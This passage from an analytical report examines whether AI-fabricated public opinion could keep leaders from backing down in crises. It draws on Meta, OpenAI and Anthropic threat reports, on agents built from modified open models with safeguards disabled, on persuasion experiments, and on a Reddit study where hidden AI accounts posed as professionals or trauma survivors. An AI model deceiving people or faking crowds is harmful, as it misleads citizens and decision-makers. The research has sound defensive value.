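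These cases all concern domestic policy, so applying them to a war cabinet is an inference. A regulator must accept comments from the public and usually has weeks to consider them. A cabinet deciding whether to fight has no such duty, and it has intelligence services that can look into a suspicious campaign. But it also has much less time, and its members still receive messages from people who say they are constituents. The plan for one campaign against Japan's prime minister included fake complaints, which shows that people with foreign policy aims have taken an interest in the method.

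Fake letters may therefore be most likely to matter in a crisis through backbenchers, the members of parliament outside the government. They have small staffs and no intelligence briefings. If one program sends several hundred letters to each of forty backbenchers, each may honestly tell the party's managers that constituents are furious. The prime minister would then hear the same thing from forty colleagues and might treat their reports as independent evidence.

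### What if the government simulates its own public?

A government can also mislead itself with AI. Officials are increasingly using simulated survey answers, which a language model produces by replying as, say, a 58-year-old shop owner from the north who votes for the governing party. A few thousand of these answers together look like a poll. Officials know that these respondents are simulated, unlike the synthetic respondents that can contaminate a real survey. The method is attractive in a crisis because the answers arrive in minutes.

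Early results were encouraging. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in American election surveys. The model's answers reproduced many of the patterns in the participants' answers, including how different groups voted.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found more serious problems. They asked ChatGPT to simulate real survey participants rating social and political groups. The averages were close to the real ones, but the simulated participants' ratings varied much less than real participants' did. The results also changed when the researchers slightly reworded the instructions and when they repeated the exercise three months later.

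A simulation that understates disagreement among voters would be a particular problem for a leader considering a retreat. The average voter may be mildly disappointed, while a tenth of the governing party's supporters are angry enough to desert it. A simulation could get the average right and miss that tenth, leading the prime minister to believe she had more room to back down than she did.

The error could also run the other way. A model has learned from text written before the crisis, which may include published experiments on audience costs. If asked how voters would judge a leader who didn't carry out a threat, it might repeat the results of those experiments, in which Americans penalized a hypothetical president years ago. Recent text may also include posts from fake accounts. An official who suspected that the anger on social media was artificial, and used a simulation to check, could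 then get some of the same fabricated opinion back as a percentage.

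## What fake public opinion has AI been caught producing?

By late 2026, technology companies and journalists had caught people using AI to invent citizens, crowds, newspapers and polling institutes for audiences in dozens of countries. Most of this material stirred up domestic disputes. Little of it called for war, and some attracted almost no attention.

### From scripted bots to swarms

Older botnets repeated a fixed script, but Schroeder and colleagues expect an AI swarm to adapt as people respond. It could test many versions of a message and quickly pass on the ones that work. Suppose one version says that leaving the island to the neighbour is cowardly, and another says that it betrays local fishermen. If the second gets more replies in coastal towns, the agents there could switch to it the same afternoon while the agents in the capital try something else. A troll farm could do this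 too, but more slowly, because its staff would have to read the replies, agree on a change and rewrite the posts.

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from simpler arrangements in which people use AI to write posts, or one operator centrally manages a set of fake personas. Two of them had also worked on the original definition of a swarm, so they had no obvious reason to play the threat down.

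They expect teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, with people supplying judgement and local knowledge and AI supplying translation, variety and volume. They cite research by Wack and colleagues on one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

### Agents that open their own accounts

In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported the closest thing yet to a swarm. Groups in Iran, China and Israel had downloaded Chinese AI models that anyone may modify and used them to build agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of much of the article, hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. American officials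 said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent this. No AI company could shut the models down, because such models can run on private computers.

The campaigns' AI agents handled every stage with little human help, which meets part of the definition of a swarm. A full swarm would also keep stable identities and adapt to its audience. People who knew about the campaigns called them crude, so the agents may have done neither well.

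Investigators concluded that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of American cities and posted divisive memes and attacks on the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. The accounts also tagged journalists and politicians, which gave the posts a chance of reaching politicians directly.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published a month earlier, describes what appears to be the same operation but gives AI a smaller role. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts run from Iran. The Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers. Meta says only that AI generated some of the content, and adds that it had not yet seen hostile groups use AI agents on a large scale.

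Both descriptions could be right. A platform can see what an account does more easily than who or what is operating it, and the officials may have had intelligence about the operators' systems. But the officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check how much the agents did by themselves. Although 35 accounts can build an audience, they are too few to make it look as though the public is in revolt.

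One of the two Israeli campaigns came closer to simulating a crowd. The *Times* traced it to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official said its agents had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's coming national election. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

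IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had been testing how people could misuse poorly protected models, in order to improve detection. According to The Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of the *NYT* investigation, he said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked, and their comments did little to boost engagement. Posting on both sides would fit an experiment, though real troll farms do it too. Either way, Israelis who read the comments during an election campaign could not have known that a company's software had written them.

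### Popularity for hire

Meta found that every covert influence network disclosed in its August report used generative AI. Some operators used it only to make profile photographs. One Russian network used it to give its invented analysts and journalists matching photographs, biographies and videos in which they spoke to the camera.

Automated commenting is more useful for faking a crowd. A network in Israel, which Meta thinks worked for several paying clients, used AI to write many comments that suited the posts they appeared under. Its operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which clusters of simple fake accounts commented on a few main accounts to make them look popular, so the platform would show them to more people.

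Meta removed a network of 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and four Facebook pages. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, although it spent only about $100 on advertising. Its messages were mostly divisive, attacking immigrants and Muslims in France, Britain and Australia, and the governments of Iran and Angola. The follower count is only a rough guide to the number of real readers, because fake accounts can follow one another.

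Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar business aimed at Malaysia. An Istanbul technology company sold access to a platform that its operators had built with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used census and electoral data to look for tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

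Users of the platform could set how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, though he may not have known about it. The platform's own records showed millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures and found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities.

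A leader's staff may see figures such as view counts and comment totals when they monitor social media. Someone who can buy views and comments could inflate the apparent audience for a real nationalist's speech without inventing any opinions. False approval could also be dangerous. If a prime minister's ultimatum to a neighbouring country received a million fake views, she might conclude that the public supported it and would punish her for dropping it.

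Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use or sell once they had aged. Meta discusses them in connection with fraud, but a political operator could use similar ones. Accounts that already look established would be useful in a crisis that lasts only days, because new ones attract suspicion.

### Polls from institutes that do not exist

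Russian operators have imitated opinion polls as well as crowds. According to Meta, a state-linked Russian organisation called ANO Dialog worked with a public relations firm to run surveys in Moldova under the name of an invented research institute. The surveys often used emotional, leading questions, and the operators then advertised the results to make their claims look like trustworthy statistics. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, first drew attention to the institute.

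A poll with a loaded question can be harder to expose than one with invented numbers. Suppose a survey about the island asks, "Should the government go on letting foreign troops humiliate our fishermen?" Most people would probably answer no. The operator could then accurately report that 80 percent answered no, and advertise the figure as opposition to any retreat. A journalist who investigated would find real respondents and real answers, because the deception would lie in the question and the pollster's identity.

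About 8,000 accounts followed the network's Facebook pages. In the United States, it paid for articles promoting Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, and surveyed Americans to find out whether they viewed him positively. So it used polls both to influence opinion and to track it.

Another Russian network also ran fictitious opinion research pages. Investigators had previously suspected some of its members of ties to the Internet Research Agency. Its targets included Ukraine, Moldova, Syria and Libya. It spent about $27,600 on Facebook advertisements, and about 64,600 accounts followed its pages. A third network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, with an index that supposedly measured how independent each country was. It spent $6,400 on advertisements and had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram.

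A government that commissions its own polls would be hard to fool in this way. Newspapers and backbenchers are easier targets, because they often rely on polls that someone else has paid for. A fake poll showing that the governing party's voters would never forgive a retreat could reach the prime minister through them.

### Who was calling for war?

Many of the campaigns tried to turn people against their own government or against one another. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. The first group posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the people running this group worked for a private company that had Chinese provincial governments as clients. The second group attacked American tariffs and accused the United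 States of betraying its allies.

OpenAI rated the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in linking critics of data centres to Beijing. Its finding that hardly anyone noticed the posts is therefore more believable than a claim that they had succeeded would have been.

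The following operations touched more directly on a conflict or rivalry between states.

| Operation | Audience | Message | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network linked to Russia's Social Design Agency (Meta) | European Union, Ukraine | Dovish: weariness with the war in Ukraine | 1,300 followers |
| Network run from France and Spain, probably for Russians (Meta) | France, seven African countries | Against Ukraine, for military ties with Russia | 184,200 followers on Facebook |
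| Network linked to a Ukrainian in Bulgaria (Meta) | Ten countries, including the US and Germany | Hawkish: support for Ukraine's military | 500 followers on Instagram |
| Iranian network in Africa (Meta) | Nigeria, South Africa and three others | Against the West and against ties with Israel | 12,800 followers on Facebook pages |
| Tariffs campaign from China (OpenAI) | US, Italy, Japan, Taiwan | Divisive: America betrays its allies | Little or no engagement |

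The Russian message about war weariness fits the theory that a state should want its opponent's public to favour giving way. The Ukrainian case is the clearest example of fake hawkish opinion in Meta's report. Its operator used language models to write articles for fake local news sites. The articles called for military support for Ukraine and warned about Russian influence. However, they put pressure on foreign governments to help in a war rather than on a leader to carry out a threat.

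Anthropic found a network of about 70 fake news sites that took sides in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. One operator used a single Claude account to run them all. The network published 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. It sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for readers in the United States, Brazil and France.

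On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another. More than 250 fake commenting accounts, most of them created that June and July, helped promote the network. Anthropic suspects that customers with a stake in the conflict paid for the work, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that a government directed it. The articles supported one side in an international dispute but did not necessarily call for that side to escalate.

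A campaign in Israel bore more directly on a leader's room to back down. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?*, reports that the watchdog FakeReporter identified more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. They promoted Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party led by Itamar Ben-Gvir, and attacked its rivals and allies. The party had already tried to punish Netanyahu for a Gaza ceasefire by leaving his governing coalition in January 2025. Making the party look more popular could make a threat to leave over another ceasefire more frightening, although 100 profiles are very few compared with its real supporters.

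Iran provides the clearest wartime case. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked within or on behalf of Iranian state propaganda bodies. They used Claude to plan what they called a "soft war" and to make official messages look like the work of foreign writers or independent news outlets. They also designed hashtag campaigns to look as if ordinary citizens had started them. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of the operations attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

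Part of the intended audience was Iranian. Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, spread the material on an Iranian messaging service. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because such channels had distributed the material on several platforms.

Material that follows the Guards' line is unlikely to call for concessions, but praising a government's war effort is different from demanding escalation. The greater risk may come later, if real citizens join a patriotic campaign that officials staged or if other officials mistake it for public opinion. The government may then find it harder to accept a ceasefire.

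### What investigators can miss

All of these examples come from operations that somebody detected and chose to publicise. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. An AI company can also monitor only the models it runs itself, not those that people download and run elsewhere. The *Times* says the Iranian and Chinese agents used downloaded models.

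Meta says it can still catch AI-enabled networks by their behaviour. It looks for technical traces and connections between accounts, which are hard to hide completely even when AI has made the writing convincing. In the Congo network, for example, the articles varied in tone, but the sites shared the same hosting and published at almost the same moment.

Meta's evidence for this view comes from the networks it caught. Its report would look the same if it had missed just as many others. A better test would be for an outsider to build a fake network and see how much of it Meta found. IntelEye's project may have come close to this, if it really was defensive research. The US security official said that social media companies noticed it.

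The record could understate or overstate the problem. It probably omits the best-hidden operations, but companies also prefer to write about striking cases, which can make ordinary propaganda seem more advanced than it is. An operation that reached tens of millions would be harder to overlook than one that reached a few thousand, so the record is better evidence that there have been few huge successes than that there are few small networks, and a small network could still matter if it reached the right forty backbenchers.

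Outsiders are also less able to check what companies report. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta 2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, warns that researchers are losing access to platform data. The United States has also dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes the center as part of the "counter-disinformation infrastructure".

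### The Russian bots that seemed to go silent

People can also see fake opinion where there is no good evidence of it. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian search and technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian bots posing as supporters of Western political movements, including Donald Trump's in the United States, Reform UK in Britain and the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in Germany.

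The most common evidence was a chart from the internet company Cloudflare, in which automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* (2026), this traffic comes mostly from Yandex's search crawler, a program that visits web pages to index them for the search engine. Crawlers are also called "bots", but they do not post on social media. One widely shared version of the chart had the Reform UK logo next to it, although the data had nothing to do with the party.

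A second chart seemed to show activity around the AfD falling by 30 percent and then by 56 percent. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted it, saying it would be telling if confirmed, and the newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim. The chart did not identify a platform or source.

Graphika, a company that maps online communities, checked the claim against accounts it was already following. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the number of posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent from one Sunday to the next. Graphika found no notable decline in any of the Western communities named in the posts making the claim. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

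Graphika's figures show only that these communities kept posting during the outage, so the outage gave no reason to think that Russian machines had been producing their posts. Some accounts could still have been fake, because Russian bots running on servers elsewhere would have kept posting too. Holnburger (2026) argues in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that the strikes could still have consequences even though the charts were misleading.

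Educated and well-connected people believed the story anyway. *The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus* (Heer, 2026) lists the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the historian Timothy Snyder among those who spread it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the strikes had crippled pro-Kremlin bots, according to a Radio Free Europe report logged in America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026). Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views in total.

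The story appealed to people who wanted their opponents' supporters to be fake. A prime minister who wants to back down in a crisis has a similar reason to believe that the calls for war come from bots.

An outage can sometimes provide better evidence. The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* reports that a network of accounts posting about British politics fell silent for 16 days after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Cyabra, the Tel Aviv company that uncovered the network, took this as direct evidence that the Iranian state was behind it. Unlike the people who shared the Cloudflare chart, Cyabra examined posts from particular accounts. But it sells disinformation detection, and some of the millions of accounts online will stop posting at the same time by chance. The silence would be much stronger evidence if Cyabra had listed the suspect accounts before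 the war began.

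## Does a fabricated majority change what real people think and say?

Fake opinion creates a real penalty for backing down only if it affects real people. Finding ten thousand bots calling for war does not show that they changed anyone's mind, but persuasion is only one way they could have an effect. For example, fake posts might convince a member of the prime minister's party who would have accepted a retreat from the island that retreat is shameful. They might leave his own view unchanged but convince him that most other members want to fight. Or they might keep him quiet at a branch meeting where he would otherwise have defended the prime minister.

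The last two effects could keep the prime minister from backing down even if nobody changed their mind about the island. If members who accept a retreat think they are alone and say nothing, their MP will hear only from those who object. However, researchers have much more evidence about persuasion than about these two effects.

### Do fake posts and articles persuade people?

Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election is a common reason to doubt that fabricated majorities influence people, because researchers detected no effect on Twitter users' opinions or turnout. Yet according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. But most of a large audience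 may see very little of the content, as happened on Twitter.

The Twitter result does not cover Facebook, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so it may have had effects that a study of opinions and turnout would miss.

Propaganda looks far more persuasive in survey experiments. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write others on the same topics. One article claimed that the United States had invented reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base. Each participant gave an opinion on four topics without reading anything, and on the other two after reading an article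 about each.

Among people who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the propagandists' claims. Agreement was 47.4 percent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's version. It reached 52.7 percent when a fluent English speaker improved GPT-3's instructions and the researchers counted only the best of three attempts on each topic.

These large effects were measured under favourable conditions. The survey showed people the article and immediately asked about its main claim, whereas someone scrolling on a phone might never open it. Most participants also probably knew little about the subjects. A dispute over an obscure island would be unfamiliar too, but in a crisis people would be hearing about it from many sources at once.

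Since then, DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, has provided a test of what AI adds to a working operation. At first the site copied articles from other sites. On 20 September 2023 it began using AI to rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that it then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. They also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch, and found that the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

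Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed at the site at the same time. But if AI was responsible, it helped the operators produce more material without making it more convincing. Quantity may matter more than persuasiveness to someone trying to fake a majority.

### Why a conversation is different from a comment

AI can also argue with one person at a time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. In two comparisons, the conversations moved opinion 41 and 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model, or about 3 to 3.5 extra points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment a month later, 36 to 42 percent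 of the effect remained.

Telling the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, although the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A swarm that spent months studying each of the prime minister's voters might therefore be little more persuasive than one that sent everyone the same claims about the island.

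Newer models have been more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with a video of a human advocate in August 2025, on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Talking to a chatbot raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for the video. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so they may have been more persuasive partly because they said more.

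In a crisis, a fake account would rarely get the sustained attention that chatbots get in experiments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes that researchers paid participants to engage with the AI, and that hostile voters might not willingly debate a stranger for six minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also identifies reaching people as the main difficulty. It estimates that persuading a voter could cost $48 to $74 with chatbots, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning, but that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily. It concludes that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat, though the risk would grow as more people used them.

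The best-known test of hidden AI persuaders on a live social network took place on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted how often the original poster awarded a "delta", a mark for an argument that had changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts earned deltas 17 or 18 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for human users.

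Some of that success may have depended on lies about who was speaking. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, describes objections to accounts that claimed professional authority or personal trauma. In the island crisis, similar accounts could pose as veterans or fishermen's widows.

The Zurich experiment shows that an undisclosed AI commenter can change the mind of someone who has asked for counterarguments, which most people arguing about a national humiliation have not done. Its accounts also tried to persuade people through argument rather than by appearing to be a majority.

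### What if everyone else seems to agree?

A majority can influence people without offering a better argument. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. The participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. They agreed much less often when Asch let them write their answers privately, which suggests that many had changed what they said but not what they thought.

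*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which 127 British and American participants each joined a group chat with three AI agents. Depending on the condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout, only one did, or the opposition grew from one agent to three. On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest, but on questions of value, such as which policy to prefer, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

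If this pattern holds outside the experiment, a fake majority could more easily convince voters that the neighbour has moved missiles onto the island than that the island is worth a war. "Most of the country will never forgive a retreat" is also a factual claim, and a voter could believe it while personally preferring to retreat.

Some of Lee and Lee's participants resisted. When the agents seemed repetitive or scripted, these participants often suspected coordinated pressure and became surer of their original view. A clumsy campaign for war could therefore strengthen support for backing down. But the participants were talking to AI agents in a chat window and might react differently to accounts that seemed to belong to their neighbours.

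*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a real campaign. It used messages that two American disinformation campaigns had posted repeatedly, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other spreading a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some of the 1,200 participants saw identical copies of the messages, some saw versions reworded by ChatGPT, and some saw control posts.

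People who saw the reworded posts estimated public support for the false story to be higher than the control group did. On average, though, they were not significantly more likely to believe it. A fabricated majority may therefore mislead people about what others think even when it doesn't persuade them. The evidence that the rewording itself raised perceived support is weaker. Identical copies had no clear effect, but the difference between reworded and identical posts was not statistically significant.

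Closely divided opinion may be especially easy to distort. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), researchers promoted an opinion to participants without revealing its source. When they promoted the second most popular opinion, it changed places with the most popular one in 70 percent of cases. In a country narrowly in favour of retreat, similar promotion of the hawks' view might make them look like the majority, and some people might then join them.

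A single account can also change whom people listen to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) added one AI account to small networks of real people. Of the participants, 70.2 percent chose to follow it at least once, and they also tended to follow people whose views were closer to its own. The account gave accurate information, which may have made it more appealing than a hawkish bot would be.

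There is little evidence on groups in which AI accounts outnumber people. For *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), researchers asked people from Chinese universities to agree with their partners on descriptions of abstract shapes, and varied the share of AI agents from none to 75 percent. The agents influenced what the groups settled on, but the 75 percent condition included only six people. Describing shapes also doesn't engage people's patriotism, as an international crisis can.

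### How silence can outlast the bots

In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid isolation. Their silence makes their side look smaller, so more of them stop speaking.

A small example with invented numbers shows how bots could start this. Suppose 100 party members are discussing the island online. Sixty would accept a retreat (the doves) and 40 would not (the hawks). All the hawks and 20 of the doves speak whatever happens. Another 20 doves speak only if at least 40 percent of the voices they hear are dovish, and the most cautious 20 need at least 55 percent. Everyone speaks at first, and then 25 hawkish bots join the discussion.

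| Stage | Doves speaking | Hawks speaking | Bots | Dovish share of voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bots | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Bots arrive | 60 | 40 | 25 | 48% |
| The most cautious doves fall silent | 40 | 40 | 25 | 38% |
| The next 20 doves fall silent | 20 | 40 | 25 | 24% |
| The platform removes the bots | 20 | 40 | 0 | 33% |

Nobody has changed their mind, but real hawks now outnumber real doves by two to one in the discussion. The silent members have no reason to start speaking again, because the doves' 33 percent share is still too low for them. An official who checked every remaining account would find only real people. A private poll would show that 60 percent of members still accept a retreat, and publishing it might get the silent members to speak again.

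How far real people behave like the cautious members is uncertain. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which social media users were much more likely to voice an opinion when they believed their network agreed. This fits Noelle-Neumann's theory, but the survey cannot rule out other explanations, such as outspoken people choosing friends who share their views. The paper also cites research in which anonymity made people more willing to express unpopular opinions online. Doves may therefore keep talking on an anonymous forum after going quiet in a party chat group where everyone knows their name.

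Encouragement from a single stranger does not seem to make people say more. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used either an ordinary-looking account or an obvious bot to give awards to Reddit users. The awards did not increase how much people posted in the next 12 hours, across 2,442 cases that included a comparison group given no award. Some awards from the bot may have reduced posting.

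The researchers avoided political topics and gave each user only one award, so the experiment did not test a hostile crowd. Oda and colleagues also cite research suggesting that bots, though individually weak influences, can make up for this by being persistent, well placed and numerous.

Abuse is a more direct way to silence people. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass politicians and journalists with personalised attacks that look spontaneous, and that the targets might withdraw from public life before anyone identified the source. This is a projection. In the island crisis, the fabricator could make the prime minister look isolated by driving just a few prominent supporters of compromise off the air for a week. Other members of parliament might then decide that defending her was not worth the trouble.

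### Did student bots swing an election?

A fake crowd may have changed votes in Capture the Narrative, a 2025 competition run by the University of New South Wales in Australia. Student teams built bots to influence a fictional presidential election on a mock social network. In Bizz Buzz's *How AI-powered misinformation can dent election outcomes*, the organisers say that 108 teams took part and that their bots wrote more than 60 percent of the content, producing over 7 million posts in four weeks. The left-leaning candidate, Victor, narrowly won. When the organisers reran the election without the students' bots, his opponent, Marina, won with a swing of 1.78 percent.

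*Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) describes the voters as also being bots, AI-generated agents with invented backstories and political leanings. The exercise therefore shows that some AI programs can influence others, which may be little evidence of how real Australians would respond.

Other research gives reason to doubt that AI agents can stand in for people here. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their opinion on a topic, such as whether penalty shootouts should decide football matches, and then read three messages from their peers. AI copies, each given one person's profile and the messages that person read, did not reproduce people's changes of opinion well. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which also relies on simulated people, warns that they can respond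 to social influence differently from real people.

The 1.78 percent swing also comes from comparing two elections. Simulated citizens may not vote the same way twice even when nothing has changed, so the organisers would need to run both versions many times to know how much of the swing the bots caused.

The exercise is more informative about how bots get posts noticed. When one of a team's 40 bots posted, the other 39 liked the post within minutes, which was enough to put it at the top of the trending page. The mock network imitated early Twitter, and a real platform may be harder to manipulate. Still, this part of the result depends on how a platform ranks posts, not on whether simulated voters think like people.

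### Is a crisis different from an election?

*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Persuading large numbers of people is difficult with any technology. The essay cites a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

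Simon and Altay attribute this to voters' existing loyalties, interests and trusted sources, and to the competition for attention online. AI makes messages easier to write but does not remove these obstacles. Repetition does not reliably persuade people either. Repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely.

This is a strong argument that bots are unlikely to persuade a nation to go to war. It is weaker against the other two effects, changing what people think others believe and whether they speak up, because most of the experiments it cites measured votes and attitudes instead.

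Someone who worries about fabricated majorities in crises could also reply that crises differ from elections. Voters have months to think about candidates they often know well, while in a crisis they may have days to react to events in a place they have never heard of, and they may be angry or frightened.

The evidence is strongest for prior knowledge. Dash and colleagues found that the reworded posts increased perceived public support more among people who were less familiar with the topic, but they had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Goldstein and colleagues' survey found large effects and used many obscure claims, which is consistent with this. But people quickly become familiar with a crisis that dominates the news.

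None of these experiments tested people who feared an approaching war, so they cannot show whether strong emotion makes a fake majority more convincing. Teams in the Australian competition found that outrage attracted more engagement than praise, but that engagement came from simulated citizens. Fear could also make a fake majority less effective if frightened people turn to broadcasters and official statements instead of strangers online.

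Simon and Altay accept that large numbers of people can change their beliefs quickly. When Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, people soon believed that Ukraine was at war. Their essay attributes this to trust in journalists, whose reports agreed. If that explanation is right, a fake crowd would have the most influence if reporters described its anger as the nation's. People who trusted those reports could then come to believe in a hawkish majority without seeing any bots themselves.

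Bots can appear quickly. The University of Adelaide's *Bots manipulate public opinion in Russia-Ukraine conflict* (2022) describes a study of 5.2 million tweets with hashtags supporting one side or the other, posted in the two weeks from 23 February 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion. The researchers attributed between 60 and 80 percent of the tweets to bots. Despite the title, these figures measure how much the bots posted, not whether they changed public opinion.

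A fabricator has less time to build an audience in a short crisis, but the effects also have less time to fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about 60 percent of the persuasion had disappeared after a month. Such an effect would matter little at an election two years away. But the prime minister's party could vote to remove her within days of a retreat, while its members were still angry or still believed that everyone else was angry.

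## Did fake opinion limit leaders in the Asian crises of 2025 and 2026?

Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, lost power in 2025 after the leak of a phone call in which she tried to calm a border dispute. In May of that year, India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days, which infuriated some Indian nationalists. Since November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has refused to withdraw a remark about Taiwan that enraged China. Fabricated material circulated in all three crises. To judge whether it limited these leaders, we need to know what they had said, how they could back down, how much of the pressure was real and who faked the rest.

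### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to pursue the attackers and their backers "to the ends of the earth". On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it called terrorist bases. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft and promised to retaliate. The two countries attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery until 10 May, when they agreed to a ceasefire.

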